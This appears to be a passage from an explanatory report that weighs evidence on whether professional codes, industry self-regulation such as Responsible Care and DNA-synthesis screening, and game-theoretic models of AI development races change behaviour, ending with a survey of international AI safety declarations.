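| US–China promise on trade secrets | Detected break-ins fell, but the fall began over a year earlier | Doubtful, since they also fell in countries without a promise | For two or three years at most |
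| Military AI | No documented change | No evidence of it | No documented case |

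## Do codes of conduct change what people and companies do?

The effects of norms are easier to test in professions and industries than among a few powerful states. When a profession or industry writes its own code of conduct, researchers can often compare hundreds of people or factories that the code covers with hundreds that it doesn't.

### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work with computers, updated its code of ethics in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's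 culture and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 cases, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any case, for students or professionals. Some cases left little room for a difference because nearly everyone who didn't see the code chose the same action. Asked whether to take company data home to finish some work, 32 of the 34 students who didn't see the code chose to stay late at the office instead, as did 27 of the 29 who saw it. In a case about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of two actions, compared with 50 percent of the rest. One gap of that size could easily arise by chance among the study's 22 such comparisons. A larger study might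 have found a modest effect.

A short reading exercise can't test what happens when an employer trains people in a code for years, when a colleague brings it up in a meeting, or when someone could lose their job for breaking it. Participants also reported only what they would do. The control group had read about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line reminder rather than with no reminder at all.

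Knowing about a similar real case did seem to matter. One of the study's cases resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's pollution only during official tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write such software. Students who didn't mention it were more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known stories may work better than rules. However, the study didn't randomly assign students to know the story, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

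Experiments on codes and reminders have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Questions about law and ethics made Americans much less willing to bomb an Iranian city in the survey experiment described earlier. In another famous experiment, people cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but 19 laboratories repeated it in 2018 with more than 4,600 participants and found no such effect.

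A code may change behaviour more when peers enforce it than when people only read it. In the early 1990s Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed students at 31 American colleges and found less admitted cheating at those with honour codes, under which students often judge one another's offences. Students' beliefs about their classmates' behaviour predicted cheating better than whether their college had a code. Honest students may prefer colleges with honour codes, which could explain part of the difference. Most programmers face no similar enforcement. The ACM can expel a member, but a programmer doesn't need to belong to it to get a job, whereas a doctor who loses a medical licence has to stop practising.

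### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version by 2000.

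The American code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on emissions. It asked companies to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less office paper. Each company's chief executive signed an annual self-assessment of its progress, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code.

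American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Simply adding up pounds of pollution would treat arsenic like rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical according to how small a spill triggers emergency rules, so that one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same line of business would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by the difference:

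*relative emissions* = *actual weighted emissions* − *expected weighted emissions*.

A plant with a positive score is dirty for its kind. To score a company, they averaged its plants, giving larger ones more weight.

Dirtier companies and companies in dirtier lines of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. They had good reasons to join, because campaigners and regulators were more likely to pursue them, and after an accident they could cite their membership as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. They could also learn more from other members, because they hadn't yet made the cheap improvements. King and Lenox describe the code as a possible "smoke screen", since outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones when both belong to the same programme. This selection effect is the reverse of the one in the earlier invented example of a safety-testing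 code, where cautious companies were the keenest to sign.

Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they hesitate to say that the code made things worse, but they found no benefit with either method.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so looking only at that total would make the programme seem more effective. Lenox attributed the fall mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Similarly, American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members reduced the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39 percent after 2017, but we can't tell from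 this figure how much they would have reduced it without the programme.

King and Lenox also found that the industry improved faster after 1990 than before, but the acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care. They suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, the code changed behaviour, but mostly among companies that never adopted it.

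### Better comparisons and outside auditors

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, doubt that King and Lenox's data could settle the question. The estimate from King and Lenox's more careful method came only from the few companies that joined or left during the study. The method also relied on factories' unreliable reports of how their output had changed. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report the ratio of new output to old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

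To deal with self-selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for something that would push a company to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. If Dow Chemical joins because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a better estimate of the effect of membership.

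An early version of their study found no reduction in pollution on average, and in several calculations an increase of 7 to 9 percent in toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. The 2013 published version, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year over that period. One possible reason for the increase is that members felt less outside pressure once they had joined. But if Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving polluting work to Louisiana, the method would wrongly count the increase in Louisiana as an effect of Responsible Care. The evidence that the code failed to reduce emissions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased them.

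The same two economists estimate in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that Responsible Care membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The accident and emissions results may fit together because a company that prevents an explosion protects its own workers and equipment, while a company that reduces routine emissions mostly benefits other people.

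Critics had often blamed the lack of outside checks, and from 2005 the association required members to be certified by an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. This second result covers only the added effect of certification, so membership may still have reduced accidents earlier.

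These results suggest that third-party compliance checks, which are often recommended, were not enough on their own in the chemical industry. Auditors mainly certify a company's management system, and a company can run a well-documented system and still pollute heavily. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

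King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute assesses its members' plants, and by 2000 it had twice shared its findings with the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. That is plausible, but almost every company joined at about the same time, so there is no group of non-members to compare them with.

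### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA from sequences their customers submit have a more promising code. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. In 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to check both their customers and the sequences ordered. Members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to legitimate laboratories, and they have since agreed not to make any sequence that most closely matches smallpox.

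IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* put the founders' share of the world's gene-synthesis capacity at about 80 percent. But the trade magazine GEN reported that there were 40 to 50 such companies, so roughly nine in ten were outside the consortium. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, and a later statement on SynBioBeta still gave its share as about 80 percent. The share of orders screened could be higher or lower than 80 percent, since some non-members also screen and members are not equally busy.

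If a consortium member refuses an order, the customer can try a company outside the consortium. An attacker needs only one careless supplier, so a code that covers 80 percent of capacity may remove much less than 80 percent of the danger. An attack is harder to plan if the attacker doesn't know which suppliers are careless, so Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want published information to leave that unclear. They also aim, by 2030, to get more than 80 percent of companies, not just of capacity, to screen both orders and customers.

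Members make mistakes too. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them, including consortium members, sent the DNA. To join the consortium, a company must demonstrate that it can screen orders, but the consortium doesn't require another test afterwards, according to EBRC.

It is also unclear how much the code changed what the founders did. According to GEN, they already had years of experience with their own screening methods, so they would probably have kept checking many orders without it. The code may have mattered more to later members, which had to be able to screen orders before joining and got the consortium's help setting up their systems. In the code's favour, members have kept paying for checks and turning away some customers for more than fifteen years, although for most of that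 time nothing obliged them to.

### How a code could work

A code might change behaviour in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Members teach one another better methods | Could explain the fall in accidents that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found; King and Lenox found no benefit for emissions |
| Peer pressure | Executives are embarrassed to lag behind other members | The chemical association thought this its best tool, but King and Lenox found no faster improvement |
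| Expulsion | A company that breaks the code loses the benefits of membership | Untested in the chemical industry, which had expelled nobody by 2000 |
| Outside audits | Auditors find failures that a company would hide | No discernible benefit in Vidovic and colleagues or Li and colleagues |
| Buyers' requirements | Customers refuse to buy from companies that ignore the code | Untested in the Responsible Care studies; the basis of new American rules on DNA |
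| Defence against regulation | Companies behave well so that governments won't pass a law | Fits the nuclear institute, where a regulator stood behind the code |

Information is probably the easiest of these to provide, because members want it when it saves them money. Where good behaviour costs more, information can't do much, and a code needs some kind of penalty. Trade associations are badly placed to impose one because they depend on their members for money, and King and Lenox add that competition law often limits how far companies can punish one another.

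### Codes as a substitute for law

Critics argue that industries write codes mainly to keep governments from writing laws. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that the public health researcher Michael Givel studied confidential documents from the chemical association and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The weak results for emissions are consistent with his conclusion.

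But a company that wants to avoid a law has a reason to make its code work, at least while the law seems likely. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical model in which some companies cut pollution to protect a programme's credibility, even though others do nothing, because a strict law would cost them more. In 1991 the EPA launched a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. EPA (2016) describes the evidence as mixed, with an early study finding that participants cut their emissions more than other companies did and later studies finding little effect. It also notes that participants and non-participants face the same threat of a law. If both groups cut their emissions to avoid one, comparing them will miss the threat's effect.

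A code can also become the basis for a law. In 2010 the US government recommended that DNA companies check both sequences and customers, as the IGSC's members had agreed to do. Officials and companies had been drafting their texts at the same time, so each probably influenced the other. In 2024 the government went further and required recipients of federal funding for life sciences research to buy from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025.

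The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more genetic letters, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. Unlike the companies' code, the policy provides for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test suppliers and their screening tools, and for researchers who break the rules to lose federal funding for up to five years. Privately funded buyers can still use uncertified suppliers.

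The DNA companies support a screening law rather than using a code to avoid one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support for compulsory screening among the reasons for its political momentum, and NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. They have a commercial reason, since companies that screen have to compete with others that save money by not screening. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which the companies that a rule governs shape it to suit themselves. Congress had two bills before it in November 2026, and NTI wanted them combined into one law covering every supplier, whoever the buyer is.

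## Why would a developer keep a costly norm if its rivals might not?

A DNA company that turns down a suspicious order loses one sale to a supplier that doesn't screen orders. A frontier developer that delays a model for more testing could lose much more, perhaps its lead over the industry. Whether the delay makes sense depends on what its rivals do. Economists study such decisions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

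### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to keep a norm, such as finishing safety tests before release. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one developer, and the same numbers apply to its rival.

| Outcome for one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the norm | 3 | 5 |
| It breaks the norm while its rival keeps it | 5 | 3 |
| Both break the norm | 1 | 1 |
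| It keeps the norm while its rival breaks it | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer always does better by breaking the norm. It gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival keeps the norm, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival breaks it. Both therefore break it and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Trust doesn't help, because a developer gains most from breaking the norm when it is sure its rival will keep it.

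*Game Theory*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tells the story that gives the stag hunt its name. Two hunters lose sight of each other while hunting a stag, which neither can catch alone. Either could leave to go after a hare. Each would rather have half a stag than a hare, but a hunter who waits for a partner who has left gets nothing. Neither wants to abandon a partner who stays, so each needs only assurance that the other will stay.

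A developer doesn't need complete assurance that its rival will keep the norm. If it thinks the rival will do so with probability *p*, keeping the norm is worth 5*p* on average and breaking it is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so keeping it is the better choice once *p* exceeds one third. The threshold rises with more rivals. With five, any one of which could spoil the result, the developer would need to be about 80 percent sure that each will keep the norm.

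Norms should therefore work much better in a stag hunt, where players only need to be confident that the others will cooperate, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by breaking the norm unless something besides shared expectations changes the payoffs.

### How danger decides the game

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask which facts about a technology make restraint possible. In their model, two companies choose how fast to improve their AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the better of the two AI systems gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves to match safety research.

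Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. A company's profits grow at rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's AI improves. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is a constant rate *λ* whenever AI is ahead of safety research. In an equilibrium, neither company can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

| Risk of disaster | Equilibria |
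|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Both race; lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the two limits | Both race, or both pace |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Both pace; all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The limits come from what a company loses by slowing down. If both companies slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is harmed less by its rival's, so its net loss is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If only one slows down, it loses the full (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

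The middle range resembles a stag hunt. Both companies would be better off if both paced, but one that slows down while its rival is determined to race gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. In the low range, both companies earn more when they race than when they pace, so they face no dilemma. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' profits and leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so other people might still want the companies to slow down.

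Faster safety research lowers both limits, since pacing then sacrifices less growth. Patience can also help, if the risk rises as AI gets further ahead of safety research. Real companies don't know *λ* and disagree about it. A developer that thinks the danger is small will see itself in the low range, where a rival's assurances wouldn't change its decision.

### Repeated play and hidden breaches

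Developers release models year after year, and this repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that players who meet again can use their next move to reward or punish the other's last one. The harshest punishment is to stop cooperating permanently after a single breach.

Call the four payoffs *T* for breaking the norm alone (5), *R* for mutual restraint (3), *P* for mutual breach (1) and *S* for keeping the norm alone (0). As in the tariff example of Downs and colleagues, *δ* is the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. Permanent restraint is worth

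*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *δ*).

A developer that breaks the norm gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*). Multiplying both totals by (1 − *δ*), restraint pays if *R* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δP*, or

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The developer has to care at least half as much about the next round as about this one.

This assumes that the rival notices the breach after one round. If the breach stays hidden for *k* rounds, the developer receives *T* in each of them before the rival retaliates. Restraint is then at least as good as breaching if *R* ≥ (1 − *δ*ᵏ)*T* + *δ*ᵏ*P*, which gives *δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

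| Rounds before the rival notices | Smallest *δ* at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about a breach months late. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model. In the middle range of danger, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a company can build up a lead before its rival responds, which turns the stag hunt into something like a prisoner's dilemma even though the technology is just as dangerous. If the danger is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal progress.

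Restraint is also weaker when one developer might win the race for good, because that possibility lowers *δ*, the weight a developer gives the next round. Suppose *δ* would normally be 0.95, but there is a probability *q* that somebody wins before the next round. Retaliation can hurt a cheater only if there is a next round, so *δ* falls to 0.95 × (1 − *q*). Restraint holds for *q* up to about 47 percent if a rival notices a breach after one round, but only up to about 11 percent if the breach stays hidden for four. A developer that expects AI to start improving itself soon, and the leader to pull away for good, therefore has little reason to fear retaliation in five years.

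If everyone knows which round is the last, the case for restraint is even weaker. Nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so both players break the norm then. They therefore have nothing to lose by breaking it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the Chainstore Paradox. Restraint becomes possible again if the players don't know when the game will end, as long as the end is not too likely in any one round, but the chapter doesn't consider this a satisfactory solution. Breaking the norm in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, so they still need some way to settle on the better equilibrium.

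When permanent retaliation means an AI race, the company that retaliates endangers itself too. Rivals will therefore believe the threat only if that company would be better off racing than holding back alone.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a well-known early model of a single, unrepeated race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner that took half the possible precautions would have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster.

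A high *μ* means that skill mostly decides the race, so skimping on safety gains a team little. Hostility, which the model calls enmity (*e*), measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

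| Teams | Hostility | *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As one would expect, the race is safer with less hostility, fewer teams and more reward for skill. Surprisingly, it is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. In the first row, such teams take every precaution, because each has an even chance of winning and a small cut in safety would improve its odds too little to justify the danger. A team that learns it is weak will cut its precautions to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, a strong team also cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind.

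There are exceptions. When hostility is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win.

This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who want companies to reveal more, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* interact only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety to give up. In a repeated game, developers can also use it to detect a breach while there is still time to respond. Publishing how close each developer is to a breakthrough may therefore be riskier than publishing whether it ran the tests it promised, although in practice the same inspection might reveal both.

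### The prize and the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up development. The model covers the period between AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. They use another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

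Gan identifies two reasons why competing companies go too fast, even by their own standards. First, a company that finishes early is more likely to win commercial leadership. Finishing a year ahead of two level rivals raises its chance of winning from 33 percent to 55 percent. Second, a catastrophe at any company destroys the business of all three, but each company considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

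In Gan's baseline, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent to a company. Of this, 0.25 points come from getting the money sooner and 2.5 points from better odds of winning the prize. The company ignores the harm to its two rivals, so it keeps speeding up until the hazard per month saved is three times as high, about 8.3 percent. (Hazard here means the monthly risks of catastrophe added together.) With *N* companies, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share *π* of the industry's value, and a contest sensitivity *κ* that measures how much a head start helps, the general formula is

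*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A common rule binds every competitor at once. If all three companies finish a month earlier, nobody's odds improve, so the only benefit is the 0.25 percent from getting the money sooner. Companies that set a rule together would stop speeding up once the hazard reached 0.25 percent per month saved, about one thirty-third of the level that racing companies accept.

| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
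|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |

How much ending the contest reduces risk depends on whether it happens first. Taking away the prize, which ends the contest, removes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk that a common rule would remove, or about 91 percent, if it is the first change. If the companies first start counting the full harm of their own speed, ending the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. The average over the two orders is 65 percent.

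One company's restraint achieves much less than the common rule would. If one of the three companies cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that the rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. If the prize is small compared with the rest of the business, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up instead.

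Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from finishing early. It could still reduce the risk by improving safety work. If every company used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. But the companies would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because a safer race is more attractive. With the same share of computing power used for safety, a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

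All these figures are illustrative. Gan took the assumptions of 18 months of racing, a 75 percent risk and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies use half their computing power on capability, then adjusted the strength of the contest until they did. The 69 months is calculated from these assumptions and depends on them. With a racing period of 36 months, for example, the common rule would lengthen it to 84 months.

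The results change more when the estimated danger is lower. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the contest explains only 44 percent of the difference on average. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, makes companies settle on the assumed 50 percent.

The model also assumes that safety research steadily makes later AI less dangerous. If it didn't, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Amodei made a similar objection to the pause proposed in 2023, saying that nobody knew what to do with the extra time.

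Gan lists other limits of the model. Its companies are identical, choose one level of research for the whole period, and can't respond to each other, so they can't retaliate. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and what customers lose by waiting for better AI. The common rule therefore maximizes the companies' combined profits and might be too strict or too lax for everyone else.

The finding about the Accord also follows almost directly from how Gan set up the model. In the model, companies care only about money and survival, so a promise can't affect their speed unless it limits speed. If a company lost its best researchers or its largest customers by breaking a norm, finishing early would be worth less than 2.75 percent a month, and the company would slow down somewhat. The model shows how strong an incentive a norm would have to overcome, but it doesn't measure how strong real norms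 are.

### Secret progress between countries

A common rule still leaves each participant with a reason to cheat in secret. Gan (2026) studies this in *Agreements Have a Clock* for two countries that agree to pause AI development. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other fails to respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that is caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0, so cheating gains it nothing once the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

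That requirement is easy to meet at first, but it gets harder during a pause because there is less time to catch a cheat. In Gan's example, the lagging country is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up with a paused leader, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader's advances. Computer chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret project could move faster the later it started. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year of pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

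Gan says that the values behind these payoffs are not based on evidence. The result also assumes that overtaking the paused leader, even temporarily, brings an important gain. If only finishing first mattered, the trailing country would gain nothing decisive by cheating, since the leader would restart and still finish first. The safer conclusion is that a pause that is easy to check in its first year may be much harder to check in its third.

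### An experiment with paid volunteers

These models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what people did. Its main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

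Unsafe also earned more than Safe in every round, whatever the opponent chose. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe opponent, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or split them in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

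Round by round, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, since two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that it is a different game, called Deadlock. The risk of a setback changes this over the whole race, as their formulas for players who never vary their choice show:

| Maximum risk of setback | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
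|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 60 or 90 percent, these payoffs form a stag hunt, in which two players who trust each other should both stay Safe. But a player can still gain by cheating a little. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum risk, a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-Safe opponent would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. That player would average about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. So even when developers who trust each other have good reason not to abandon a norm completely, they can still gain from small breaches.

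The data did not support the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but both groups chose it about 56 percent of the time. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict their choices, but it didn't. The group with a 10 percent maximum, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

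The clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. In one version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this link was weaker.

Players who were behind took more risks when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the evidence for this is weaker than the study's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The researchers found these patterns after seeing the data, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment. Every participant had a rival, so the study can't show how people would have behaved without competition.

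Like companies, the volunteers could see a rival's moves, didn't know when the race would end, and competed for a prize that mostly went to the winner. An executive might plausibly copy a rival's risky choice too. But the volunteers received only £2 for about 20 minutes and a bonus of at most £5, and they decided alone, whereas a company has directors, lawyers and investors who can slow or hasten a decision. The volunteers' risks threatened only their own earnings, so the experiment leaves out the danger to other people that safety norms are mainly meant to prevent. They also couldn't talk to each other or make promises. We can therefore learn something from the experiment about how people react to a rival's risk-taking when no norm has been agreed, but very little about whether an agreed norm would have restrained them.

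## What have governments and companies agreed about AI?

Unlike the volunteers in the AI race experiment, governments and AI companies can make promises to each other, and since 2019 they have published many declarations, codes and accords. Most contain some version of the idea that humans must stay in control of AI and developers must test their models for severe harm. The commitment to human control has spread further, because almost any government can agree to it as long as nobody defines it, whereas testing takes money and time.

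### From the OECD to New Delhi

| Text | Who joined | Who stayed out | Most specific duty on control or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, May 2019 | 42 countries, including the United States | China, though it backed similar G20 principles a month later | Build in safeguards, such as room for human decisions, that suit the context |
| UNESCO recommendation, November 2021 | 193 member states, including China | The United States, then not a member | As a rule, don't leave life-and-death decisions to AI |
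| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 governments, which invited companies to follow it | China, which is not in the G7 | Test models before and after release, partly through independent outsiders |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Developers of frontier models have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing |
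| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others | Don't develop or release a model if safeguards can't keep severe risks below a set threshold |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | The United States and Britain | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | None beyond voluntary measures |

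Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and 28 countries endorsed the resulting declaration, according to dig.watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. The declaration, which both the United States and China supported, warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, partly because people might fail to keep it doing what they intend. But the governments left responsibility for safety with the developers and didn't promise to enforce it.

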